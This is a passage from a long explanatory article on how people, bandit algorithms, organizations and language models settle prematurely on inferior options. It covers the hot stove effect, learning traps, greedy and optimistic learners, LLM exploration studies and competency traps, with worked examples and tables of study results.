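Showing players forgone payoffs, meaning what each rejected bean would have done, can separate the two accounts. The gap should disappear if it comes from missing information, but remain if it comes from extra attention to bad results.

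Fazio and colleagues ran this test with 208 students. The gap was large among students who saw results only for the beans they accepted, but there was no gap among those who saw a result for every bean. Whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losses made no difference. The two feedback groups did about equally well overall, so seeing the foregone payoffs changed which mistakes people made more than how many.

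The bad-news account better explained how players judged beans they had never seen. When a new bean was equally similar to known good beans and known bad ones, players tended to call it bad. On a scale from −1 (everyone says bad) to +1 (everyone says good), responses to such beans averaged −0.14. This tendency was just as strong in players who had seen every result, so missing information can't explain it. It also remained after the researchers controlled for how well each player had learned the good and bad beans.

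A computer model supports this division. Eiser et al. (2003) trained a small neural network on the same 36 beans, without designing it to give bad results more weight. When the network learned from every bean, it made no errors. When it learned only from the beans it "ate", it recognized nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. Selective sampling is therefore enough to produce the gap between learning about good and bad beans. But the network was no more pessimistic about new beans than this gap explained, which suggests that people bring the extra pessimism to the game. Fazio's *BeanFest* therefore treats the learning gap and the pessimism about new beans as separate traits that the game can measure in the same person.

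In most of these experiments, the good and bad results were the same size. Fazio and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases, and people may well attend more closely to a bad result that could ruin them. Still, Denrell's theory of risk taking also predicts that people will take more risks when they see foregone payoffs, and he notes that experiments support this. Attention to bad news alone doesn't easily explain this effect, since foregone payoffs include bad news too.

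### Rules that are too simple

Each bean's effect stayed the same, so players' mistakes came from confusing similar beans, not from unlucky payoffs. A learner can also go wrong by forming a rule that is too broad. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. It describes one that arises from selective attention, which psychologists usually consider helpful in complicated environments.

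In a simple version of the problem, a person decides whether to open packages that are blue or red, and square or round. The four kinds are equally common. Opening a blue square package loses 1 point, opening any other kind gains 1, and leaving a package closed gains nothing. After opening a few blue squares, the person concludes that blue packages are bad and stops opening them. The red ones keep yielding 1 point, so the rule seems to work. Opening a blue round package would show that the rule is wrong, but the person no longer opens any blue packages.

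The correct rule earns 0.75 per package on average. Avoiding everything blue earns 0.5, which is no better than opening every package without looking. More experience does not help a person who avoids everything blue, because every result they see is consistent with that rule.

Rich and Gureckis found that people who saw results only for what they chose mostly behaved as if only one feature mattered, while those who saw all the results generally took both features into account. People kept learning the one-feature rule even under several interventions that the researchers had expected to help. This mistake is harder to correct than one caused by an ordinary run of bad luck, because a person who tries a blue package again at random has an even chance of getting a blue square, which would seem to confirm the false rule.

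Young children seem less vulnerable. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* tested preschoolers, early school-aged children and adults on a task with a learning trap. The children explored more than the adults and learned the task's true structure better. However, exploring can lower a participant's score in such a task, so caution was not necessarily a mistake for adults who cared mainly about their score.

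### First impressions and trust

People also choose whom to spend time with, and usually avoid those they dislike. Denrell (2005) argues in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* that bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones, even if people judge what they see without bias.

Suppose a new colleague is pleasant half the time, and everyone judges the colleague by their latest meeting. People who can choose will meet the colleague again only if that meeting was pleasant. The share of them with a bad impression is 50% after one opportunity to meet, 75% after two, and 87.5% after three. The person at the next desk cannot avoid the colleague, so their chance of having a bad impression stays at 50%.

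Denrell uses this difference in exposure to explain why people think better of those who live or work near them. It could also explain negative views of other social groups, if people mix mostly with their own, and systematic differences in how supervisors rate their staff. A supervisor may rate some employees higher simply because daily contact has corrected a bad first impression of them. The ratings may still be unfair to the others, even without favouritism, which is the common explanation for such differences.

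Trust has the same structure. In a typical trust game, one player can hand money to another, who then either shares the proceeds or keeps them. A player who trusts the wrong person finds out, but one who refuses to hand over money never learns whether the other would have shared. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment in which people honoured trust 80% to 90% of the time, more often than players expected of each other.

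*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether missing feedback keeps people's expectations of others' trustworthiness low. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. Some then learned how every person would have behaved, some learned this only about the people they had trusted, and some got no feedback. On the whole, participants underestimated how trustworthy the people in the videos were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Those who got feedback about everyone were less cynical than the other two groups.

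This shows that the missing results matter, but not that they caused the cynicism. Participants who received no feedback also underrated others, so they probably arrived with low expectations. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* also describes another explanation, that people underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since caution may explain why people start out with low expectations, and one-sided feedback may explain why they keep them. But if caution determined people's estimates regardless of the evidence, feedback about everyone should not have changed them.

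*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, argues from economic games that social norms, and not only expectations, play a large part in why people trust. Someone who trusts a stranger out of obligation will sometimes see how trusting turns out when their own estimate would have led them not to try it. Such norms should therefore weaken the bias, much as popularity does for a restaurant or a hotel.

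### Stereotypes without group differences

An agent can misjudge a group without a bad experience or a dislike of outsiders. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) simulated agents that repeatedly asked a member of one of four groups for help. Members of every group helped 90% of the time. The agents initially estimated each group's chance of helping at 0.5 and used Thompson sampling to choose which group to ask.

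If the first group an agent asks is helpful, the agent's estimate for that group rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This makes the agent more likely to ask the same group again, and another success raises the estimate to 0.75. Its estimates for the other three groups stay at 0.5. Over 40 rounds, the typical agent spent most of its time with one group and rated it higher than the rest. Which group this was depended on chance.

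The agents neglected the other groups mostly because the one they had found was good enough, rather than because of bad outcomes with the others. The underestimates also depend on the agents' initial estimate. If it had been 0.9, they could have neglected three of the groups just as much but underestimated them much less.

Bai and colleagues then had people play the game in an imaginary city. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,005 participants, one set chose whom to work with, and another met equal numbers from each group in random order. A third set did not choose, but saw the same partners and results as someone who had. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help, and the true answer was 90.

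| How people met the groups | Favourite group | Second | Third | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Saw someone else's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Met all groups equally | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Even people who met all groups equally perceived some differences, partly because ranking the groups by preference turns chance variation into a pattern. But people who chose which groups to meet perceived considerably larger differences. Those who saw someone else's choices and results perceived slightly larger differences than the choosers did, so the lopsided sample seems to matter rather than the feeling of control.

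An agent in this game has no regret in the technical sense, since all groups are equally helpful and it loses nothing by sticking to one. Its choice harms the groups it ignores, so an agent that aims only to maximize its own payoff has no reason to correct the error.

### Tests with language models

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* extended this work to stereotypes with more than one dimension. In its hiring game, players fill a series of jobs, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor, with candidates from four invented groups. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game, with 40 hires per run and 30 runs for each model and type of prompt.

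A score from 0 to 2 measured how strongly each group ended up in particular kinds of job. A score of 0 means a group's members are spread evenly over four classes of job, and 2 means they are all in one class. Random hiring scores about 0.25, because 40 hires are too few for a perfectly even spread. People scored 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models tended to score higher than their predecessors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku when neither reasoned step by step.

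Wu and colleagues compared separate runs to check whether the models had picked up associations with the invented names in training. For most models, the group that got a given kind of job varied between runs about as much as it did between people, which suggests that the pattern came from early results within each run. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. Without step-by-step reasoning, its assignments were more alike from run to run, so some of its pattern may have come from something else.

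Most models spread their hires more evenly when the chance of success was 10% rather than 90%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned step by step first. As with the agents that asked for help, early success seems to have discouraged exploration more than early failure did.

Models learn well from experience in some tasks. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people and models chose cards from several decks. Some decks really were better than others, so settling on a favourite was the right thing to do. People and models all shifted towards the better decks over time, but the models did so faster, with an improvement slope between 0.47 and 1.03, compared with 0.37 for people.

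*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) addresses the question of belief and taste more directly, because it measured what models expected as well as what they chose. A model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. For each job it accepted, it gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. It saw outcomes only for the jobs it accepted. The researchers picked the jobs so that the model would succeed at about half of them.

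As Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained experience, it accepted far fewer jobs, although its predicted chance of success fell only slightly. The researchers interpret the large drop in acceptance as a sign of strong risk aversion, but a risk-neutral agent could also behave this way if its prediction slipped from just above one half to just below. If the researchers are right, the model was turning down work it expected to be profitable, and correcting its estimates would not be enough to make it accept.

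## How a learner settles for good on an inferior option

Underestimating the best option does more harm than underestimating any other. In incomplete learning, the learner stops trying the best option after finitely many trials and so never discovers that it is best.

The classic account is the economist Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), which considers a shop that can charge one of two prices. The owner does not know how likely customers are to buy at each price, but updates by Bayes' rule, plans ahead, and values early profits more than late ones. Even so, the owner may end up charging the less profitable price forever, because testing the other price again would cost more in expected profit than the owner expects to gain from the result. Two shops with identical customers can therefore settle on different prices even when both owners reason well.

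A greedy agent gives up more easily than Rothschild's shopkeeper, because it never considers what a test might reveal.

### One trial of each option

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The agent tries each option once and then follows the greedy rule, choosing at random if the two averages are equal.

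| First result of A | First result of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | The agent stays with A for good |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | The agent stays with B for good |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | The agent picks at random until one option succeeds, then stays with it |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | The agent can end up with either |

In the second row, A fails and B succeeds. Each outcome has probability 0.4, so the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A's average is now 0. Because B has succeeded once, its average can fall towards 0 but never reach it, so the greedy rule never returns to A.

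In the third row, B is the first to succeed in 40% of cases, which adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 to the probability that the agent abandons the better option. That probability is therefore at least 25.6%, before counting the last row.

Each choice of B yields 0.2 less reward on average than the better option, so the expected regret grows by at least 0.05 per round, or about 51 over 1,000 rounds. Bandit theorists call this linear regret because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They regard it as the basic sign of failure, since the regret of good algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

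### Why more initial trials may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to try each option several times before following the greedy rule. If the agent starts with ten trials of each, the chance that A fails every time is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But A doesn't have to fail every time for the agent to abandon it. Two milder events are enough:

- A succeeds at most three times in its ten trials, so its average is 0.3 or less. The probability is 5.5%.
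- B's average is above one third after its ten trials and stays there after every later trial. The probability is 34%, because B's average tends to settle at 0.4.

The options' results are independent, so both events occur with probability 0.055 × 0.34, or about 1.9%. That is roughly 180 times the chance of ten straight failures.

Researchers had long believed that the greedy rule fails quite generally, but had proved it only in special cases until *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved a general result. The paper models a stream of customers who each choose one of two products after seeing all earlier reviews. Each customer wants the best product for themselves and has no reason to experiment to help later ones. If everyone picks the product with the higher average rating, the customers together behave exactly like a single greedy agent.

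Failure in this model means that no customer ever chooses the better product after the initial reviews, which is worse than incomplete learning. Suppose each product has N initial reviews. If the products' true averages differ by less than about 1/√N, the guaranteed minimum chance of failure is proportional to 1/√N, so collecting four times as many reviews only halves it. For a larger difference d, this minimum shrinks exponentially with N × d². Initial reviews therefore work well when one product is clearly better, but poorly when the two are close. Choosing the worse product loses less per round when the two are close, but the loss continues for as long as people keep choosing it.

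### Why modest optimism leaves a risk

People don't always rank options by their plain averages. Banihashem and colleagues allow each customer to value a product at any number within a range around its sample mean:

sample mean ± √(η/n)

Here n is the number of times people have tried the product, and η (eta) sets the width of the range. With η = 1 and 25 trials, a customer may value the product at up to 0.2 above or below its observed average. The range contains the true average with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), which is 73% for η = 1 and 96% for η = 2.

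An optimist uses the top of the range and a pessimist the bottom. Customers can also favour one product, give more weight to recent reviews, or pick a value at random. Whatever mixture of these habits they have, the probability of failure is at least

e^(−O(η))

O(η) means at most a constant times η, where the constant depends on the set-up, including the number of initial reviews, but not on how many customers follow. More optimism can therefore make failure exponentially less likely, but any fixed amount leaves a risk that does not shrink as more customers arrive.

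The proof extends the two-event argument from the ten-trial example. A is again the better option, and each option has had N initial trials. Optimism can raise the value of A by at most √(η/N), and pessimism can lower the value of B by at most the same amount. If A's average falls more than 2√(η/N) below B's, no customer within the allowed range will choose A.

An average of N results typically varies by about 1/√N through chance. A's average must therefore fall below its true value by about √η times that amount, or somewhat more if A is much better than B. The probability of such a large deviation falls roughly as e^(−constant × η), like the tail of a bell curve. B's average must also stay forever above a level slightly below its true value. This has a positive probability, because most of the risk of a large fall comes in the first few trials. Nobody tries A during this time, so A's average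 stays low without further bad luck. The two options' results are independent, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the bound.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that when all customers are optimists, regret falls exponentially with η in much the same way. But failure becomes negligible only if η grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does in the exploration algorithms described under "Corrections to what the agent tries".

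Pessimism doesn't help. However pessimistic people are, the theorem for pessimists gives the same guaranteed failure rate as the one for people who use plain averages. A pessimist subtracts more from the value of an option with few trials. As people keep choosing the inferior option, B, its deduction shrinks while the deduction for the better option, A, stays the same, so B's lead tends to grow.

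Banihashem and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations at each of several levels of optimism and pessimism. The two options had averages of 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.51 and 0.49. Failures were common over 1,000 rounds, and less optimistic learners failed more often. Some of the stronger optimists were still stuck after 10,000 rounds.

### A Bayesian learner can fail too

A learner that updates by Bayes' rule can still settle for good on an inferior option if it always chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's prior gives option 1 an expected payoff of 0.6 and option 2 an expected payoff of 0.5. If the prior is correct, there is a probability of at least 0.1, the difference between the two expected payoffs, that the learner will never try option 2.

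The proof tracks the expected lead of option 1, which starts at 0.1. As in Denrell's theorem about Bayesian estimates, a rational learner cannot expect new evidence to move this lead in a particular direction. The lead when the learner first tries option 2, or at the end if it never does, must therefore still average 0.1 over all possible histories. This lead is zero or negative in histories where the learner tries option 2, and at most 1 in the others. For the average to be 0.1, at least 10% of histories must be ones in which the learner never tries option 2.

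Ignoring option 2 is harmless when it is worse. But if the prior leaves some chance that option 2 is much better than option 1, as most broad priors do, then in some of these histories the learner is ignoring the better option. Banihashem and colleagues show that expected regret then grows linearly.

### When the greedy rule succeeds

These results assume that the agent can learn about an option only by choosing it. The greedy rule can do much better when the agent gets the missing information some other way.

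A learner that follows the greedy rule, always choosing the option that looks best so far, can still do well when the right choice varies from case to case. If one drug suits younger patients and another suits older ones, a doctor will prescribe both without trying to experiment. If each drug's benefit also changes with age along a straight line, results from older patients help the doctor estimate how the same drug would work in younger ones. Banihashem and colleagues cite several proofs that the greedy rule works well in such settings, but the proofs need strong assumptions about how much the cases vary and what kind of formula links them to payoffs.

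The greedy rule can also do well when there are very many good options. An agent that wrongly gives up on one restaurant in a big city can move on to another that is nearly as good. In one version of this result, the options' true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are many more options than the square root of the number of rounds (for 10,000 rounds, many more than 100). The agent may never find the best option, but its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

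In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give an exact condition for success when the agent knows something about how the options' payoffs are related. The agent has a finite list of possible worlds, each giving the average payoff of every option, and one of them is true. In every round, the agent finds the world that best fits the results so far and chooses that world's best option.

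Their condition, self-identifiability, holds when learning the true average of any inferior option would be enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose A's average is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and the agent knows that the two add up to 1. If it keeps choosing B, it will learn that B's average is about 0.4. A's must then be about 0.6, so the agent switches without trying A again. Knowing only that the best option's average is at least 0.5 would also be enough, because B's is lower.

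If the agent knows nothing of this kind, its list may include a decoy, which is a false world where an option that is actually inferior has its true average but is the best one available.

| World | Average of A | Average of B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| Decoy | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |

An agent that believes in the decoy chooses B and receives a reward of 0.4, as expected. However many times it chooses B, the results fit both worlds equally well. Only results from A could distinguish the two worlds, and the agent has no reason to try A.

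A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, the greedy rule's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever data the agent starts with. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each option, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best option forever.

This is a limited defence of the greedy rule, because almost any algorithm succeeds in a self-identifiable problem as long as it stops choosing options it has already shown to be inferior. Many common problems, however, have decoys. The greedy rule fails in almost all problems where payoffs are a linear or polynomial function of an option's features, and in almost all where the agent knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. When cases vary, the rule can succeed if payoffs are linear, but it usually still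 fails if the agent knows only that similar cases have similar payoffs.

"Fails" here means that the probability of getting stuck is above zero. The theorem's lower bound on this probability can be extremely small, so the theorem shows where the greedy rule is unsafe in the long run, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is likely to get stuck.

### When each person chooses several times

Customers who make only one choice gain nothing from experimenting, but those who expect to choose several times might. Their small experiments could add up to enough exploration for everyone. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) tested this idea mathematically in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. One of their examples is people who try several ways of prompting an AI system and share the results.

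In the model, each person makes a fixed number of choices, m, between two options that succeed or fail. They see everyone's earlier results, update by Bayes' rule, and plan their m choices perfectly. Each try carries a small penalty, and people can skip a turn. They may care about how many successes they have, whether they have at least one, or whether they have no failures.

For every m, there is still a positive probability that people try the better option only a few times and then give up on it, so expected regret again grows linearly. This happens because a person experiments only if a good result could change one of their own later choices.

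Suppose m is 2, and a person starts out considering every success rate equally likely. After seeing nine failures in nine trials of an option, they expect it to succeed 1 time in 11. One success would raise this to only 1 in 6. If they expect the other option to succeed half the time, even a success would not make them switch, so they don't try the first one. The next person sees the same record and makes the same decision. A larger m keeps people trying an option through more failures, but a long enough run of bad luck still makes them stop.

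This failure does not occur if payoffs never vary and each person makes two choices and cares only about the better result, because the first person then tries both options and everyone learns which is better. Failure can also disappear if trying an option carries no penalty and people cannot skip a turn. Someone who needs only one success has no preference between the options after getting it, so their remaining choices may happen to test the neglected one. The proven minimum probability of failure falls exponentially as m grows, but Banihashem and colleagues leave open how fast the actual probability falls.

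### Language models choosing between two options

Language models can show the same kind of early commitment. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues described bandit problems in prompts and had models choose round by round. The models of that time mostly failed to explore enough. GPT-4 did well in a configuration where it was told to reason step by step and was given a summary of past results instead of a raw list.

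In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 30 runs of 50 rounds each.

Within a run, all three tended to choose the same peer almost every time. Many runs ended with close to 50 choices of the better peer, and many others with close to none. An upper confidence bound rule, which favours options with few trials, mostly chose the better peer while still checking the other.

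A wrong final choice is weak evidence in this task because the peers are similar. Even after 25 questions each, the better peer would be ahead only a little over 70% of the time. If a greedy agent tried each peer once, there would be a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better one failed and the worse one succeeded, and the agent would then never return to the better one. It is more telling that the models committed to a peer within the first few rounds, when they had almost no evidence. In larger experiments with several agents, Choi and colleagues told models to balance exploration and exploitation, and the models often did worse than if they had chosen peers at random.

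### Habit, learning and the order of the options

A model can also stick to an option because of how the prompt presents it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. They ran 200 games of 100 trials for each combination of model, reward structure and output randomness setting.

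In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither was the better choice. On the first trial, the models almost always picked planet X, which the prompt named first. At the least random setting, DeepSeek then chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of games, Gemini 2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%.

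The order of the options explains the models' first choice better than their later habit. X made up 61% of all choices for Gemini 2.5 with the least random setting, and in other settings about 55% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for DeepSeek. If the models had simply preferred X, nearly all games would have ended with it, but these shares mean that many settled on Y, presumably because of early results. A greedy agent would behave similarly, staying with a planet that has given a reward when the other has given none.

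In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. At the least random setting, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of trials, which Wang and colleagues describe as rigid exploitation. However, X was always the better planet, and the models favoured it from the start. A model that ignored every result and always chose X would have scored at least as well. Making Y the better planet in half the games would have separated learning from the effect of order.

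The researchers also fitted a learning model to the choices, combining the weighted update rule with a choice rule like that of Le Mens and colleagues. Its two parameters correspond to b and s. When the planets were equally good, b was between about 0.09 and 0.22, so the tested models appeared to change their estimates slowly. The value of s was close to 5, the highest the fit allowed, so even small differences between estimates nearly determined the choice. Together, slow updating and high sensitivity to small differences can turn a lucky start into a lasting preference. But the fit had no separate term for habit, so a tested model that just repeated its last answer could look like a slow learner.

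Making the model's output more random was a poor substitute for exploration. In the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time and found gold about 50 times per game, compared with 74 times in the least random setting. The randomness made it revisit the worse planet, Y, even after the evidence against Y was strong.

### What training on bandits changes

Developers can train models directly on bandit problems. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, this way. Some versions learned from worked examples of an upper confidence bound rule. Others learned by reinforcement, with rewards for high payoffs, low regret, or matching the rule's choice.

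The researchers then tested each version in 64 new games of 300 rounds, six times the length of the training games. The table below gives some of the results for the 7B model on problems with five options. The last column shows the share of games in which the agent never chose the best option from round 150 onwards.

| Agent | Average payoff | Choices of the best option | Best option abandoned by round 150 |
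|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Rewarded for payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching the rule | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Upper confidence bound rule | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training clearly raised the average payoff, but it also made the model more likely to abandon the best option. The untrained model kept trying inferior options as well, so it earned less but never abandoned the best one. After training, the model chose the best option either almost always or very rarely.

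In the last column, 9.4% is six games out of 64 and 4.7% is three, so the differences between the trained versions could be due to chance. The upper confidence bound rule would eventually return to the best option in a longer game, but a trained model might not.

The model with the highest abandonment rate shows why. The upper confidence bound rule in this study gives each option a score of

average payoff + C × √(log t / n)

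where t is the current round, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and C is a constant, here 0.5. In 98% of its explanations, the model rewarded for matching this rule instead used

average payoff + C × √(log(n + 1) / n)

The model's version leaves out t, the round number. Suppose the agent has tried an option twice. Under the original rule, the option's bonus is 0.70 in round 50 and 0.84 in round 300, and it keeps rising until the agent tries the option again. Under the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.37. If an option falls too far behind, the agent never tries it again unless the leading option's results get worse.

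The model often made arithmetic errors and did not follow its own formula exactly. When it departed from the formula, it picked the option with the highest average more than 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training reward encouraged this. Late in a game, the upper confidence bound rule usually chooses the option with the highest average, so a model can match the rule's choices most of the time without learning to explore as the rule does.

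### Abandoned search in unfamiliar games

Real tasks rarely come with a short list of options. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often strange rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row and could use what they learned in earlier attempts. In the comparison below, all models used the same software for calling tools and keeping notes. A score of 100 is the best known or estimated result.

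| Model | Best score in a series | Average score | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

The newer models scored far higher than GPT-5 Mini and improved far faster. The studies of two-option choices used GPT-5 and older models, so their results may overstate the problem in current models. But the scores don't measure how often the newer models stopped searching too soon.

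The records of individual games show that Claude Opus 5 sometimes settled on an inferior option. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, it tried to fuse two valuable gems and failed. It then wrote down that it should never combine gems of that level, treated its list of recipes as complete, and repeated a plan that scored 426 points out of a possible 791. Another version of the agent rewrote its own instructions after each attempt. After seeing jade and opal fail to combine, it ruled out a range of other combinations that it had never tried, and its score stayed at 83 for the last three attempts.

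These agents drew too broad a rule from one failure, much like the people who stopped opening all blue packages after finding that blue squares were bad. The agents' error did not come from an unlucky payoff, since the games always respond the same way to the same actions. Writing the rule down made the error harder to correct, because later attempts started from the rule instead of the evidence. The cases illustrate how search can stop, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

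Some repetition had more to do with the order of the options. In three of its five attempts at a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets. The menu changed between attempts, and the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. Kimi K3 instead compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and salt.

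People who played the same games seemed more willing than the agents to change their approach. Li and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring people with several versions of Claude Opus 5 on games that stayed the same between attempts. Consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical sequences of actions. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents in 52 of 238 (22%).

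The comparison favours people because the researchers picked the best three of the 21 to 30 who played each game. The average participant's best score was 43.6, well below that of most of the models. With so few human cases, the difference in recovery could also be due to chance.

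## When practice keeps an inferior method ahead

Most of the learners described so far chose among options that never changed, and they went wrong because they had seen too little of the better one. Methods, though, usually improve with use. Levitt and March point to aircraft factories, where studies from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the number already built rose, roughly according to

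C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

C_1 is the labour cost of the first airframe, C_n is the labour cost of the nth, and a measures how fast the factory learns. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labour cost per airframe by about 20%, and the hundredth airframe costs less than a quarter as much as the first. Researchers have since found similar curves in many industries, though the speed of learning varies widely.

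An organization therefore learns which method to use while learning how to use it. Levinthal and March compare this to a person learning whether to think like an economist while learning how to do it. The organization uses a successful method more, gets better at it, and then has even more reason to use it. This is efficient if the method has the highest potential of those available. If it does not, the organization keeps using an inferior method, which is called a competency trap. Even exact estimates of current payoffs don't prevent this, because they leave out how much each method's payoff would improve with practice.

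### A better method that starts badly

Suppose a firm's old method pays 60 per use and has stopped improving. A new method pays

100 − 70 × 0.9^n

where n is the number of times the firm has already used it. The first use therefore pays 30, and each use closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100.

| Use of the new method | Payoff | Total gain or loss compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | −30.0 |
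| 2 | 37.0 | −53.0 |
| 4 | 49.0 | −80.7 |
| 6 | 58.7 | −88.0 |
| 7 | 62.8 | −85.2 |
| 10 | 72.9 | −55.9 |
| 13 | 80.2 | −2.1 |
| 14 | 82.2 | +20.1 |
| 20 | 90.5 | +185.1 |

The new method first beats the old one on its seventh use. By then the firm has given up 88, which it recovers by the fourteenth use.

A greedy learner that tries each method once gets 60 from the old method and 30 from the new one, so it returns to the old method and never leaves it. The payoffs contain no randomness, so another firm making the same comparison would get the same result.

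How long a trial must be depends on how the learner summarizes its results. A learner that compares the latest payoffs will prefer the new method after seven uses. One that compares sample means needs 14, because its average still includes the low early payoffs. On the tenth use, the new method's payoff is 72.9, but its sample mean is only 54.4. A learner that uses the weighted update rule with b = 0.5 needs eight uses. Giving recent results this much weight makes the hot stove effect worse when payoffs vary by chance, but it helps here because the firm was less skilled when it got the early results.

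Keeping the old method is not always a mistake. A firm that expects to do the job only ten more times would lose 56 by switching. The same is true of a firm that cares much less about later payoffs than about earlier ones. If it values each use at a fraction d of the one before, switching gains

40/(1 − d) − 70/(1 − 0.9d)

which is positive only if d is above about 0.88. Levinthal and March note that rapid turnover of decision makers tends to make distant returns count for little. A manager who expects to leave after ten uses would bear the cost of the switch and leave the gain to a successor.

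### What makes the trap more likely

Levitt and March expect an inferior method to survive more easily when the alternative is only slightly better. The example shows the same pattern. In each row below, the new method starts at 30 and the old method yields 60.

| Potential of the new method | Share of the remaining gap closed per use | First use that pays more than 60 | Uses needed to repay the cost |
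|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7th | 14 |
| 70 | 10% | 15th | 40 |
| 100 | 5% | 12th | 26 |

When the potential is 70, the firm has to wait almost three times as long for a much smaller reward. It also loses less by keeping its current method, so the trap is most likely when the inferior method does the least harm per use.

Slow improvement within the new method has a similar effect, as the last row shows. Fast learning about which method to choose makes the trap more likely, because a firm that moves quickly to whatever looks best will leave the new method before practice improves its results. Levitt and March credit Herriott, Levinthal and March (1985), in *Learning from Experience in Organizations*, with the finding that speed has opposite effects in these two kinds of learning.

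Switching quickly can also keep a firm from mastering any method. A firm that tries five methods like the new one for three uses each ends up about 349 behind a firm that kept the old method, whereas giving all 15 uses to one of them would have put it 44 ahead. Levinthal and March describe a "failure trap" in which disappointing results prompt a search for something new, which also disappoints because nobody has practised it yet. Aspirations fall more slowly than they rise, so a respectable result may still count as a failure. Most new ideas are bad, so a firm cannot escape the trap simply by persisting with every one. "Corrections to what the agent tries" discusses this problem, including protected trial periods and March's 1991 model of the balance between old and new knowledge.

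### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Levinthal and March treat the competency trap as part of a wider problem. Learners learn best from results close to them, so they tend to neglect distant times, distant places and failures.

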